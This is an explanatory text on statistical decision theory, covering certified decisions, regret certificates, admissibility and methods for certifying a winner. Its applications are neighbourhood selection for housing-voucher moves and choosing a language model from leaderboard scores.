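Suppose σ = 1 and the analyst allows a 1% error probability at the lower end of the interval and 4% at the upper end. The interval runs from Y − 2.326 to Y + 1.751, and the as-if decision is to treat when Y exceeds about 0.29. If θ = 3, the new regret certificate is above zero in 25% of samples, compared with 15% for the symmetric interval. If θ = −3, it is above zero in 11% of samples, compared with 15% for the symmetric interval, so the two certificates are incomparable.

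Both are higher than necessary, however. An analyst who treats when Y is positive can certify a regret of at most max(0, 1.645σ − |Y|), which is never higher than either of them. If θ is positive, this certificate fails only when the analyst does not treat and Y is more than 1.645σ below θ, which happens at most 5% of the time. The case of negative θ is symmetric. Only one kind of mistake is possible for any given θ, so the analyst does not need to divide the 5% between the two kinds.

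This tighter certificate is undominated. For any r between 0 and 1.645σ, a rival can treat and certify a regret below r in at most 5% of samples when θ = −r, because the claim would then be false. The same limit applies to withholding treatment and certifying a regret below r when θ = r. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a rival within these limits makes both claims as often as possible when θ = 0 if it treats and certifies when Y > 1.645σ − r, and withholds treatment and certifies when Y < r − 1.645σ. The tighter certificate certifies a regret below r in exactly these cases, and any rival that does so as often must agree with it on almost every dataset.

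The tighter certificate is still not best. With σ = 1, an analyst could treat and certify max(0, 1.645 − Y) unless Y is between 1.52 and 1.645, and in that range not treat and certify a regret of 0. Y falls in that range with probability below 5% whatever θ is, so the analyst's certificate is valid. If θ = 3, this certificate is above zero in 6.9% of samples, compared with 8.8% for the tighter certificate.

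Nobody should want this advantage, because it consists entirely of false claims. If θ = 3, not treating has a regret of 3, not 0. The theorem's restriction on r does not remove such claims, because the lowest attainable regret is 0 whatever the truth is. A rival can improve on the tighter certificate only through false claims, so the failure of uniqueness matters little in practice for this problem.

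The failure is more serious if the action is an estimate a of θ and the loss is the error |a − θ|. The as-if decision is then the midpoint of the confidence interval, and the certificate is half its width. With σ = 1, the usual interval gives a certificate of 1.96 on every dataset. Pratt's interval, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1/4, gives about 1.64 at Y = 0 and 3.13 at Y = 5. Pratt's certificate is below 1.96 in about 98% of samples if θ = 0, but above 1.96 in more than 99% if θ = 5.

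No certified decision weakly dominates both the usual one and Pratt's. A rival that weakly dominated the usual one would need an interval that is never wider than the usual interval. By Joshi's theorem on the usual interval in one dimension, if such an interval were narrower on some datasets, it would lose coverage for some true value of θ. The rival's certificate would therefore be 1.96 on almost every dataset, which is worse than Pratt's when θ = 0.

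Yu and Hoff note that the usual interval is best within a smaller class, the unbiased confidence sets, which contain each wrong value with probability at most 95%. Among these, it has the smallest expected width whatever the true value is, and so the lowest average certificate. Pratt's interval is outside this class because it contains some wrong values almost every time.

### Problems without a most accurate bound

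In the two-option problem, a higher value of θ1 or θ2 never raises the loss of either option, but there is no most accurate bound. In a test of the point (t, t) against a higher θ1 alone, the likelihood ratio depends only on X1, so the most powerful test rejects when X1 is high. Against a higher θ2 alone, it depends only on X2. No test is most powerful against both, which allows the continuum of splits. If the analyst knows the value of option 2, only one unknown parameter remains, and the theorem's argument applies. For example, if θ2 is known to be 1 and X1 = 2, the lower bound for option 1 is 0.355, so the best rule recommends option 2 and guarantees a value of 1.

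There may also be no most accurate bound when there is only one parameter of interest, if the data do not fully determine it. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a policymaker who must use estimates from other countries to decide whether to adopt a policy at home. Suppose the policymaker has one estimate, Y ~ N(μ, 1), of the effect μ in a neighbouring country and knows that the effect θ at home differs from μ by at most 1.

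A test of θ = t must allow for μ being as high as t + 1. The one-sided test therefore rejects when Y > t + 2.645, which gives the lower bound Y − 2.645. No other test is as powerful when μ is above t + 1. But if θ = 1.5 and μ = 0.5, it rejects t = 0 in only 1.6% of samples, while a test that ignored the data could reject in 5%. So no lower bound is most accurate for every possible θ and μ.

Wald's criterion cannot eliminate any decision rule in such problems. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible if there is a range of data distributions under which the policy's effect could be either positive or negative. Under every distribution in this range, a dominating rule would have to adopt the policy exactly as often as the rule it dominates. For normal data, two rules that match in this way are the same on almost every dataset, so neither can dominate the other. Minimising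 the largest expected regret does not always settle the choice either. It has essentially one solution in some problems where the data determine the effect, but infinitely many when the effect is sufficiently undetermined.

Comparing certificates can still eliminate some rules here. The lower bound Y − 3.645 never gives a policymaker a higher guaranteed value than Y − 2.645, and it gives a lower one whenever Y exceeds 2.645.

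## Can an undominated certified decision be a bad one?

A certified decision can be undominated even if it ignores the data. Andrews and Chen give an example based on the trivial confidence set, which is empty with probability α and otherwise contains every possible parameter value. An analyst can construct this set by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and reporting the empty set if the number is below α.

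### A rule that ignores the data

When the trivial set contains every θ, the as-if decision is the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole parameter space. Its certificate is that loss,

V = min over a of sup over θ of L(a, θ).

When the set is empty, there are no losses to bound, so every number, however low, is an upper bound. By the earlier convention, the certificate is then −∞ for every action, so the analyst can recommend any action, including the worst.

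In the job training example, suppose the benefit θ is known to lie between −10 and 10. The worst-case loss is 0 from enrolling nobody and 10 from enrolling everyone, so V = 0. At the 95% level, the data-ignoring rule therefore enrols nobody and guarantees a value of 0 in 95% of samples and an infinite value in the other 5%.

If θ = 3 and the standard error is 1, the rule based on the one-sided lower bound guarantees a benefit of more than 1 in 64% of samples. The data-ignoring rule does so in only 5%, and in those samples it falsely guarantees a benefit of more than 10. The lower-bound rule almost never guarantees that much, so it does not dominate the data-ignoring rule.

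No other rule beats it either, provided that some action attains V, the loss is bounded and continuous in θ, and the data distributions share the same null sets. The last condition means that an event with probability zero under one truth has probability zero under all of them. Normal data with a known standard error meet this condition.

Suppose a rival (δ̃, R̃) weakly dominates the data-ignoring rule. Then, for every r ≤ V and every truth,

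P( R̃(Y) ≥ r ) ≤ 1 − α.

Letting r go to −∞ shows that the rival reports −∞ with probability at least α. Since the loss is bounded, −∞ is always false, and a valid certificate is false with probability at most α. The rival therefore reports −∞ with probability exactly α. That is all the error it is allowed, so its certificate must be correct with probability one whenever it reports anything else.

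Now fix a parameter value θ′. If θ′ is true, there is no chance that R̃(Y) is above −∞ but below L(δ̃(Y), θ′). Because the null sets are shared, there is no chance of this under any other truth either. The same holds for countably many values of θ′ at once, such as all the rational ones, and continuity extends it to every θ′. Hence, on almost every dataset where the rival does not report −∞,

R̃(Y) ≥ sup over θ′ of L(δ̃(Y), θ′) ≥ V.

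The rival therefore reports V or more with probability 1−α, as the data-ignoring rule does. For every r, it is at least as likely as that rule to report r or more, so it does not beat the data-ignoring rule.

The result can fail if the data rule out some parameter values for certain. If Y is uniformly distributed between θ − 1 and θ + 1, an observation of 3 proves that θ is at least 2. A rival can then beat the data-ignoring rule by reporting −∞ just as often and otherwise enrolling everyone and guaranteeing Y − 1 whenever that is positive.

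The continuity of the loss also matters. Suppose the analyst picks a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 if that number equals θ and 0 otherwise. Every number has a worst-case loss of 1, but a number drawn at random differs from θ with probability one. The analyst can therefore certify a loss of 0, while the data-ignoring rule certifies 1.

The proof needs little change if the analyst in the job training example replaces the infinite guarantee with a guarantee of 10, the largest possible benefit. That guarantee is still false unless θ is exactly 10.

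### Bets before and after the data

In *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, Müller and Norets (2016) call the trivial set "completely unreasonable". They judge confidence sets by a betting game in which an inspector sees the data and the set, and may then bet that the true value lies outside the set. Against a 95% set, a correct bet wins 1 and a mistaken one loses 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. A set fails the test if some betting strategy profits on average whatever the true value is.

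An inspector who bets against the trivial set whenever it is empty makes an average profit of 0.05, the most anyone can make against a 95% set. The usual interval for an unrestricted normal mean passes the test.

A bet placed before the data arrive would not reveal the trivial set's flaw. Andrews and Chen suggest that an analyst could show that a certificate is valid by selling insurance that pays 1 if the loss exceeds the certificate, for a premium of α, to users who have not yet seen the data. The data-ignoring analyst could sell this insurance without losing money on average, since the certificate fails in exactly a fraction α of samples. Weak dominance has the same limitation because it compares only the probabilities of certificates before the data are observed.

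More reasonable procedures can have a milder form of the same defect. In an example from Müller and Norets, X is normal with standard error 1 and its mean θ is known to be positive. The analyst takes the usual interval, X ± 1.96, and discards the values that are not positive. The coverage is still exactly 95%, but the set is empty whenever X is below −1.96.

If X = −1.9, the set runs from 0 to 0.06. An analyst estimating θ would report 0.03 and certify an error of at most 0.03, compared with 1.96 if X = 3. The certified bound is this small because X happens to be far too low, even though the data are no more precise than usual.

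### Counting only attainable losses

The theorem on ordered scalar problems excludes the data-ignoring rule by treating any certificate below L*(θ), the lowest attainable loss, as equal to L*(θ). A false certificate of −∞ then has no advantage over a certificate of L*(θ).

In the job training example with θ = 3, only guaranteed values below 3 now matter. For every g that is at least 0 but below 3, the lower-bound rule guarantees more than g in over 5% of samples, while the data-ignoring rule does so in exactly 5%. The lower-bound rule has the same advantage for every other positive θ, and the two rules tie if θ is zero or negative. The lower-bound rule therefore beats the data-ignoring one under this restricted comparison.

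The restriction is less effective in the two-option problem. Suppose both values are known to be at least 0, so the data-ignoring rule guarantees 0 in 95% of samples and an infinite value in the rest. If θ1 = 10 and θ2 = 0, the data-ignoring rule guarantees more than 9 in 5% of samples, while the equal-margin rule does so in less than 0.01%. Because a value of 9 is attainable here, the data-ignoring rule still does better at that value under the restricted comparison.

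Every other split has the same problem when one option is far enough ahead. A split uses its full error allowance when the options are equally good but less under some other truths, whereas the data-ignoring rule uses the full 5% whatever the truth is.

### When every decision rule is admissible

Dominance in expected welfare can help even less. In the earlier example, a policymaker has an estimate Y ~ N(μ, 1) from a neighbouring country and knows that the effect θ at home differs from μ by at most 1. If μ is between −1 and 1, even unlimited data from the neighbour could not determine whether θ is positive or negative.

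In such problems, every decision rule is admissible. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this for normal data with a known covariance matrix and welfare that is linear in the share of the population treated. Tossing a coin and adopting the policy only when the neighbour's estimate is negative are therefore both admissible.

The proof is by contradiction. If one rule dominated another, it would have to treat, on average, at least as large a share of the population as the other rule when θ is positive, and at most as large a share when θ is negative. When μ is strictly between −1 and 1, θ can have either sign without changing the distribution of the data, so the two average shares must be equal. The normal model is complete, which means that if a function of Y has an expected value of zero for every μ in an interval, the function is zero on almost every dataset. The difference between the two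 shares is such a function, so the rules agree on almost every dataset, even when μ is outside the interval, and neither dominates the other.

The theorem can fail without completeness. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example in which Y equals μ plus noise that is uniform between −1 and 1. One rule adopts the policy when Y > 2, rejects it when Y < −2, and tosses a coin otherwise. This rule dominates always tossing a coin because it replaces the toss only when the data determine the sign of θ. For example, Y > 2 implies that μ > 1 and hence that θ is positive.

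If θ equals μ, the problem is point-identified, meaning that the data would eventually reveal θ. Karlin and Rubin showed that only threshold rules are undominated in this case. Tossing a coin is then dominated by adopting when Y > 0, which adopts in 84% of samples if θ = 1 and in 16% if θ = −1. But if θ can differ from μ, the truth might be μ = −0.5 and θ = 0.5. The threshold rule then adopts a beneficial policy in only 31% of samples, while the coin adopts it in 50%.

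A tiny advantage can be enough to keep a rule from being dominated. Suppose θ can differ from μ by at most 0.01. The theorem still applies, but the coin's expected welfare exceeds the threshold rule's by at most about 0.00001. If θ = μ = 2, the coin's expected welfare is 0.95 lower than the threshold rule's.

Montiel Olea and colleagues conclude that it is hard to recommend any rule in such problems without a more specific criterion. They also see it as positive that no method researchers have proposed for these problems can be dominated.

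The analyst can again compare some rules by taking, for each μ, the largest expected regret over all the values of θ compatible with it. At μ = 0.5, this is 0.75 for the coin and 0.46 for the threshold rule. The coin never does better at any other μ, so the threshold rule dominates it under this criterion. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) shows that if the analyst instead minimises the largest regret over all μ, infinitely many rules achieve the minimum once θ and μ can differ by more than about 1.25 standard errors.

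A rule that the theorem shows is undominated in expected welfare can still have a dominated certificate. Suppose an analyst always treats half the population and guarantees a value of h(Y), calculated in any valid way. This rule gives the same expected welfare as tossing a coin, and no rule dominates it in expected welfare. Whenever the guarantee is correct, θ is at least 2h(Y). The analyst could therefore treat everyone and guarantee 2h(Y) if h(Y) is positive, and otherwise treat nobody and guarantee 0. The new guarantee is never lower, and it is higher unless h(Y) is zero or infinite, so the original certificate is dominated.

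Andrews and Chen note that their completeness result does not require point identification, although without it analysts often have to construct the confidence sets differently.

### What a safety guarantee cannot distinguish

A certificate can also protect a user who cannot check the analysis. Andrews and Chen consider a user who has a safe option with known loss C, where all losses are between 0 and 1. The user adopts the analyst's recommendation only when the certificate R is at most C, and otherwise takes the safe option.

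If the user adopts and the certificate is correct, the loss is at most C. If the certificate is false, the loss can be as high as 1, which is 1 − C more than the safe option, but this happens with probability at most α. The expected loss is therefore at most

C + α(1 − C).

In the neighbourhood programme, suppose children would reach an average income rank of 0.6 without any recommendations, so C = 0.4. With α = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.43, so the average rank is at least 0.57. A more cautious user could toss a coin to decide whether to adopt any recommendation with R ≤ C, which would lower the bound on expected loss to 0.415. Asking the analyst for 99% certificates instead would lower it to 0.406.

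The bound holds for every certified decision, so it cannot separate good ones from bad ones. The table compares three analysts, each with a valid 95% certificate, for a user with C = 0.4. For the rule that ignores the data, we assume every action has a worst-case loss of 1 and replace −∞ with 0, the lowest possible loss.

| Certificate | How often the user adopts | General bound | Expected loss |
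|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | never | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Data-ignoring: 0 in 5% of samples, otherwise 1 | 5% | 0.43 | up to 0.43 |
| Informative: 0.1 in 80% of samples, otherwise 1 | 80% | 0.43 | at most 0.21 |

The figure for the informative analyst comes from a sharper bound by Andrews and Chen, α + E[min(R, C)], which is lower when certificates are often well below C. The user cannot calculate this bound in advance because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data.

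Tighter certificates still help, because they let the user adopt more often. A certificate that weakly dominates another is at or below C at least as often, under every truth and for every C. The sharper bound is also at least as low, since min(R, C) never falls as R rises.

This reply works when the certificates for the additional adoptions are correct, but weak dominance does not ensure that they are. The data-ignoring certificate weakly dominates the one that always equals 1, because it is sometimes 0 and never higher than 1. Yet if the analyst recommends an action with a loss of 1 whenever the certificate is 0, the user's expected loss rises from 0.40 to 0.43. Following certificates can raise expected loss by at most 0.03 here, but it can lower it by much more, as the example of the informative analyst shows.

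The harm is limited only because losses are at most 1. If losses had no upper limit, the 5% of failures could make the expected loss arbitrarily high. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses this problem for predictions by accounting for outcomes outside the prediction set. Its method improves most on worst-case decisions where those outcomes can be catastrophic. Another solution, for nonnegative losses with no upper limit, is to adopt a decision only when its E-certificate is at most C. Andrews and Chen show that this keeps the expected loss to at most 2C, or 0.8 in this example.

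A user needs both the guarantee and beliefs about the analyst to decide when a certificate is worth following. Andrews and Chen study a user who minimises a weighted average of the expected loss under their own beliefs and the worst-case expected loss. They assume that this user expects higher certificates to go with higher losses, and expects an average loss below C when the certificate equals C. Among rules that depend only on the certificate, the user's best rule is then either never to adopt the certified decision, or to adopt it whenever R ≤ C and sometimes when R is slightly higher. A user who suspects that the analyst ignores the data has no reason to share these expectations.

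## How far do rival certificates differ on real data?

In the October 2026 version of *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen compare certificates on two real data sets, one about neighbourhoods and one about language models. Switching between valid methods usually changes the guarantee only slightly, while changing the assumptions of the decision problem changes it much more.

### Where families move

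The Creating Moves to Opportunity experiment helped low-income families with housing vouchers in Seattle and the surrounding King County move to neighbourhoods where poor children tend to do well later in life. For each census tract, a small statistical area, the experimenters had a noisy estimate of mobility, the average income rank that children from families at the 25th percentile of income reach as adults. They recommended roughly the top third of tracts by estimated mobility.

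Two earlier analyses of these estimates seem to conflict. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) found that the top third of tracts have higher mobility on average than the tracts where voucher holders live. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues asked which tracts belong in the true top third. At the 95% level, they could not exclude any of the 397 tracts in Seattle and King County from the true top third, or from the true bottom third.

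Andrews and Chen show that the two analyses suit different decision problems. Let θᵢ be the true mobility of tract i, pᵢ the share of movers who come from it and qᵢ the share who go to it. The average gain in mobility is then

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) θᵢ.

The analyst chooses which tracts to recommend, but not where families come from or which of the recommended tracts they move to. Andrews and Chen therefore define the value of a recommendation as the lowest gain over all the movement patterns the analyst considers possible.

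A number ρ between 0 and 1 controls how concentrated families' destinations can be. Families must spread over at least a fraction ρ of the recommended tracts, so in the worst case they spread evenly over the worst tracts making up that fraction. Suppose three recommended tracts have true mobility of 52, 48 and 44, and families now live in tracts that average 45. If ρ = 1, families spread evenly over all three tracts and gain 3 points. If ρ = 2/3, they may all spread evenly over the two worst tracts and gain 1 point. If ρ = 1/3, they may all go to the worst tract and lose 1 point.

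Andrews and Chen consider two cases for where families come from. Voucher origins are the tracts where voucher households with children lived in 2018. Adversarial origins are the best tracts that the analyst did not recommend, with families spread over at least a fraction ρ of the unrecommended tracts. Voucher origins with ρ = 1 give the problem that Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey studied. Adversarial origins with ρ = 0 correspond to the question Mogstad and colleagues asked, because a gain is then certain only if every recommended tract is at least as good as every other tract.

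### Guarantees for King County

The main certificate comes from a fixed-width confidence set, which extends the equal-margin rule to this problem. The analyst recommends the third of tracts with the highest estimates, calculates the worst-case gain as if the estimates were true, and subtracts a margin. With 95% probability, the margin is at least as large as the largest overestimate of the gain across every choice of a third of the tracts and every permitted movement pattern.

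The guaranteed gain for King County is 4.0 percentile points with voucher origins and ρ = 1. Andrews and Chen compare this with a lower limit of 3.8 from the hybrid method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey. The hybrid limit is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, so it uses about half of the 5% error allowance.

The guarantee falls as ρ falls because the worst-case gain based on the estimates is lower and the margin, which has to cover more movement patterns, is larger. The analyst can certify a gain for King County when ρ is at least 0.45 with voucher origins, or at least 0.8 with adversarial origins.

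In the actual experiment, the families who received help spread across 46 of the 132 recommended tracts, which suggests a ρ of at most about 0.35. The guarantee at that value is slightly negative even with voucher origins, so the data cannot rule out a loss at the 95% level if the families chose the worst of the recommended tracts. They had no reason to seek out those tracts, so this doesn't show that they lost by moving. King County is a relatively hard case. In most of the 50 largest commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market), the analyst can certify a gain at lower values of ρ.

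### Two confidence sets certify each other's choices

The fixed-width set ignores precision when choosing tracts. Andrews and Chen therefore also use a variable-width set, whose margin for each movement pattern is proportional to

Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ| σᵢ,

where σᵢ is the standard error for tract i. The as-if decision over this set avoids tracts with very noisy estimates, so it recommends a somewhat different third. Andrews and Chen then use each set to certify both recommendations. The table shows guaranteed gains in percentile points for voucher origins and ρ = 0.5.

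| Area | Tracts recommended by | Guarantee from fixed-width set | Guarantee from variable-width set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 50 commuting zones | Fixed-width set | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Median of 50 commuting zones | Variable-width set | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| King County | Fixed-width set | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Each set must give a higher guarantee to its own recommendation in every area, because the as-if decision is the recommendation with the highest guarantee over the set. Comparing each set's guarantee for its own recommendation is a better test of the two methods, and gives medians of 4.5 and 4.0. These medians do not show how often each method does better, since they may come from different areas. An analyst also cannot report the higher of an area's two guarantees as a 95% guarantee, because the two sets can fail on different samples.

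For King County, the two guarantees for the same tracts are both valid at the 95% level and differ by only one point, but the first is positive and the second is negative. A policymaker who acts only on a certified gain would therefore adopt the recommendation under the first guarantee and reject it under the second. The variable-width set would guarantee at least −0.6 for its own recommendation.

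The assumption about origins matters far more than the choice of confidence set. With the fixed-width set and ρ = 0.5, moving from voucher to adversarial origins lowers the guarantee for King County from 0.4 to −4.6. With adversarial origins, the variable-width set gives a guarantee of −5.0 for the decision selected with it, only 0.4 lower.

The results also depend on the standard for a good choice. In *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions*, Petrou-Zeniou (2026) studies the same selection problem but asks which tracts an oracle would choose. The oracle sees the same noisy estimates as the analyst and also knows the distribution of mobility across tracts, though not the mobility of each one. It picks the tracts with the highest expected mobility. Petrou-Zeniou can say with confidence that the oracle would include 9% of Seattle's tracts and exclude 44%. Mogstad and colleagues could not place any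 tract because they compared tracts by their true mobility, which is harder to learn.

### Five ways to certify a winner

In the second application, a company wants to route its queries to the best language model but has only noisy estimates of quality. Andrews and Chen use the public leaderboard from 24 August 2026 of Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The leaderboard gives each model an Elo score. A lead of 4 points means that users would prefer the higher-rated model in about 50.6% of comparisons. Andrews and Chen treat the scores as independent normal estimates with known standard errors and compare five methods.

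The **conditional** method, from Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, certifies the model with the highest estimate. It accounts for the fact that the winning estimate must have exceeded the runner-up's. Its guarantee holds with probability 95% even among only the samples in which that model wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) points out that most other methods' guarantees hold only on average over all possible winners.

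The extra protection can be expensive. Suppose the winner's estimate has a standard error of 1 and leads the runner-up's by g. The conditional 95% lower bound subtracts a margin u that solves

(1 − Φ(u)) / (1 − Φ(u − g)) = 0.05.

With a lead of 3, the margin is 1.69, close to the 1.645 that an analyst would subtract if there were only one option. With a lead of 1, the margin is 3.19, and with a lead of 0.1, it is about 30. A narrow win is weak evidence of high quality because, in the rare samples where a very poor option wins, it usually wins narrowly.

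Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey designed the **hybrid** method to avoid such extreme margins. The analyst first computes simultaneous intervals for all the options at a high level, such as 99.5%, and takes the winner's interval. The conditional calculation then also assumes that the true value lies in this interval, with a small adjustment for the 0.5% of samples in which it may not. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that the simultaneous interval limits how long the conditional interval can become. But the guarantee no longer holds separately for each possible winner.

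**Max-t** is the proportional-margin rule from the two-option example, and it recommends the option with the highest lower bound. For independent estimates, its margin grows from 1.955 standard errors with two options to about 3.65 with 394. Of the five methods, only max-t can recommend a model other than the one with the highest estimate.

*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), by Tijana Zrnic and William Fithian, corrects only for options that could plausibly have won. The analyst uses part of the error allowance to identify these options from the data and the rest to form simultaneous bounds for them.

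**Zoom**, a later method from Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), tests each possible list of true values separately. For each list, the test accepts estimates within a radius r of the true values, or within half an option's distance from the best option if that is larger. Options far behind the best therefore use almost none of the error allowance, so r can be smaller. Inverting the tests gives a confidence set, which gives a bound for the winner. Like a spending function, the method divides the error differently for different parameter values. As the winner's lead grows, the bound approaches the ordinary one for a single option. The hybrid and locally simultaneous bounds do not quite do this, because they set aside part of the error allowance for their first step.

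All five methods are already as-if decisions, so inverting their certificates cannot improve them, but they could still be dominated.

### Clear winners and close contests

Andrews and colleagues report two data sets that show how much the winner's lead matters. The first is from JOBSTART, a trial of job training at 13 sites in the United States. The best site raised earnings over two years by an estimated $6,547. The runner-up's estimate was $2,093, about three of the winner's standard errors lower. The lower end of the 95% interval for the best site is $3,615 with no correction for selection, $3,485 with the conditional method, $3,420 with the hybrid method and $2,232 with simultaneous intervals. The conditional and hybrid corrections therefore lower it by less than $200. The trial report gives no standard errors for individual sites, so Andrews and colleagues imputed them from other results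 in the report, under restrictive assumptions.

In the neighbourhood data, there are so many ways to choose a third of the tracts in a commuting zone that some rival selection always scores almost as well as the winner. Across the 50 zones, the average length of the interval for the gain is 3.3 percentile points with the hybrid method, 6.2 with simultaneous intervals and 19.1 with the conditional method. The conditional interval includes zero in 22 zones, while the other two exclude it in all 50. Andrews and colleagues see no obvious reason to require conditional validity here, because the policy question is whether this way of choosing tracts works in general.

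### Choosing a language model

On raw Elo scores, all five methods recommend Claude Fable from the full list of 394 models and Kimi K3 from the 218 non-proprietary ones. Four of the methods always recommend the model with the highest estimate, so those four were bound to agree. Within each list, the guarantees differ by at most 4 Elo points, which is roughly Claude Fable's lead over the runner-up.

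The conditional and hybrid guarantees appear highest for the full list. Andrews and Chen suggest this is because Claude Fable is a clear winner. Among the non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 is close behind Kimi K3, which may make the conditional method less favourable. Across their comparisons, the locally simultaneous method tends to do better when two models are ahead of the rest but neither is clearly ahead of the other.

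Andrews and Chen also let the company divide its queries among models. In the two-option example, dividing a budget could raise the guarantee because it averages out estimation errors. With 394 models, a confidence set that covers every mixture gives a guarantee about 10 points lower, because its margin grows with the square root of the number of models, while the max-t margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Narrowing the list to the top-ranked models beforehand, using separate data, makes up the loss but doesn't raise the guarantee noticeably above those of the five methods.

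Price makes the choice of method more important. From market shares on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, Andrews and Chen estimate that users will pay $9.24 more per million tokens for 100 extra Elo points. They therefore subtract about 10.8 points from a model's score for each dollar it costs per million tokens. Both sources have data on 160 models. Every method recommends Gemini 3.7 Flash from the full list, even if the price penalty is halved or doubled.

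The five methods disagree on the 87 non-proprietary models. GLM 5.3 has the highest price-adjusted estimate, with Mimo 2.5 close behind, but the standard error for GLM 5.3 is much larger. Max-t recommends Mimo 2.5 because Mimo 2.5 has the higher lower bound, while the other four methods recommend GLM 5.3. Max-t also gives the highest guarantee of the five. Every method recommends GLM 5.3 when the price penalty is halved and Mimo 2.5 when it is doubled. Being able to recommend a model other than the one with the highest estimate therefore matters only when the top estimates are close and differ in precision.

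### Guarantees about regret

The recommendation also depends on whether the company wants a guarantee about quality or about regret. At the estimated price penalty, a two-sided version of the max-t set recommends GLM 5.3 when the loss is regret. If the intervals are symmetric and the two leading models also have the two highest upper bounds, the worst regret from choosing one of them is the other's upper bound minus the chosen model's lower bound. This difference is smaller for the model whose interval has the higher midpoint, which is the model with the higher estimate, whatever the standard errors.

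Andrews and Chen report both ordinary certificates and E-certificates for regret. For Claude Fable on raw scores, the ordinary 95% certificate is 20.45 Elo points and the E-certificate is 7.29. An E-certificate limits the average ratio of regret to certificate, not how often regret exceeds the certificate, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. By Markov's inequality, the E-certificate implies a 95% certificate of 7.29/0.05, or about 146 points, so 20.45 is much better for a user who only wants a 95% bound.

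### Why one data set cannot show dominance

A single data set gives only one value of each certificate, under one unknown truth, and the better method can easily have the worse value. In 5% of samples, the rule that ignores the data and issues an infinite guarantee would rank first in any such comparison.

Some rankings can be proved to hold on every data set. The max-t guarantee is the highest of the max-t bounds, so the guarantee for Mimo 2.5 had to be at least as high as the max-t bound for GLM 5.3. It was also higher than the locally simultaneous and zoom guarantees for GLM 5.3, but no such proof covers that advantage, which could disappear with new data.

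Neither the conditional method nor the max-t method weakly dominates the other. When two equally good options have independent estimates with standard errors of 1, the conditional bound is lower than the max-t bound in about 84% of samples, and its median is lower too. When one option is far ahead instead, the conditional margin is close to 1.645 in almost every sample, while the max-t margin is still 1.955.

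Andrews and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations based on JOBSTART, in which they multiply all the estimated effects by a common factor to narrow or widen the gaps between the sites' effects. The conditional interval has a longer median length than the simultaneous interval when the gaps are small, and a shorter one when they are large. The hybrid interval has a shorter median length than the simultaneous interval at every factor they try. This is a good reason to prefer the hybrid interval for similar data, but it does not establish dominance.

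## How can one choose among undominated rules, and what does the choice assume?

An analyst who computes several valid certificates and reports the tightest loses the guarantee. The analyst therefore has to choose on some other basis, which requires assumptions that the data do not provide.

### Keeping the tightest certificate

The two-option example began with this mistake. The guarantees X1 − 1.645 for option 1 alone and X2 − 4.935 for option 2 alone are each valid at the 95% level. But when the options are equally good, the higher of the two guarantees is false in 9.75% of samples.

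Rules that already allow for both options have the same problem. The higher of the equal-margin and proportional-margin guarantees is the larger of X1 − 1.955 and X2 − 4.935. When the options are equally good, this higher guarantee is false in 7.4% of samples. Subtracting a further 0.34 restores the 95% level, but the result is another way of splitting the 5% error rate between the two options.

This problem arises when several models each produce a valid prediction set. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, warn that choosing the smallest set can invalidate its coverage. Their remedy limits how strongly the choice can depend on the data.

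Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, study problems in which each action has its own uncertain outcome, such as a patient's response to each of several drugs. A 95% prediction set for each drug does not ensure 95% coverage for the drug that the doctor chooses after comparing the sets. They therefore require coverage only for the outcome of the action that the doctor chooses using the sets. They prove that the best average guarantee under this requirement is no higher than under a stricter one that demands coverage however the action is chosen.

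Selection can also happen after the analysis, if users hear only about informative results. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that a prediction set containing every possible outcome is never wrong, so all the errors fall among the informative sets. The same is true of certificates. In the job training example, suppose the true benefit is 0.1 and the standard error is 1. The best rule guarantees a positive benefit in 6.1% of samples, and about 82% of those guarantees are false because the guaranteed benefit exceeds 0.1.

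### Three valid ways to choose, and their costs

The analyst can fix the rule before seeing the data. This uses the whole error allowance on one rule, but that rule may turn out to be poor, for example if the analyst commits to option 1 and option 2 is far better.

Alternatively, the analyst can divide α among the candidates. With k certificates, each at level 1 − α/k, the probability that any of them fails is at most α, so the analyst can safely report the tightest. For the two single-option rules, the margins become 1.960 and 5.880, almost the same as the proportional margins. The loss of precision is greater when many candidates tend to fail on the same samples. Ten certificates based on the same normal estimate would each need a margin of 2.576 standard errors instead of 1.645, even if they were nearly identical.

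The analyst can also choose the rule on one part of the data and compute the certificate on the rest. The certificate is valid because the rule is fixed given the first part. If each part has half the data, the standard errors rise by a factor of √2, and the margins for the single-option rules become 2.33 and 6.98. Using only a fifth of the data for the choice reduces the margins to 1.84 and 5.52, but makes the choice less reliable. If option 1 is better by 5, estimates from a fifth of the data rank the options wrongly in 24% of samples, compared with 6% for the full data.

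### Averaging over possible truths

To choose a rule in advance, the analyst can give each possible truth a weight and minimise the weighted average of the certificate. More generally, the analyst can choose a penalty B(R, θ) that rises with R and minimise

∫ E_θ[ B(R(Y), θ) ] dπ(θ)

over all valid certified decisions, where π contains the weights. If only one certificate attains the minimum, it is undominated, because any certificate that beat it would have an average at least as low.

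Both π and B have to come from outside the data. A simple average of the certificate is a poor penalty because it rewards false claims. The rule that ignores the data and reports −∞ in 5% of samples has an average of −∞, which is lower than any sensible rule's average. Counting only attainable losses, as before, avoids this problem.

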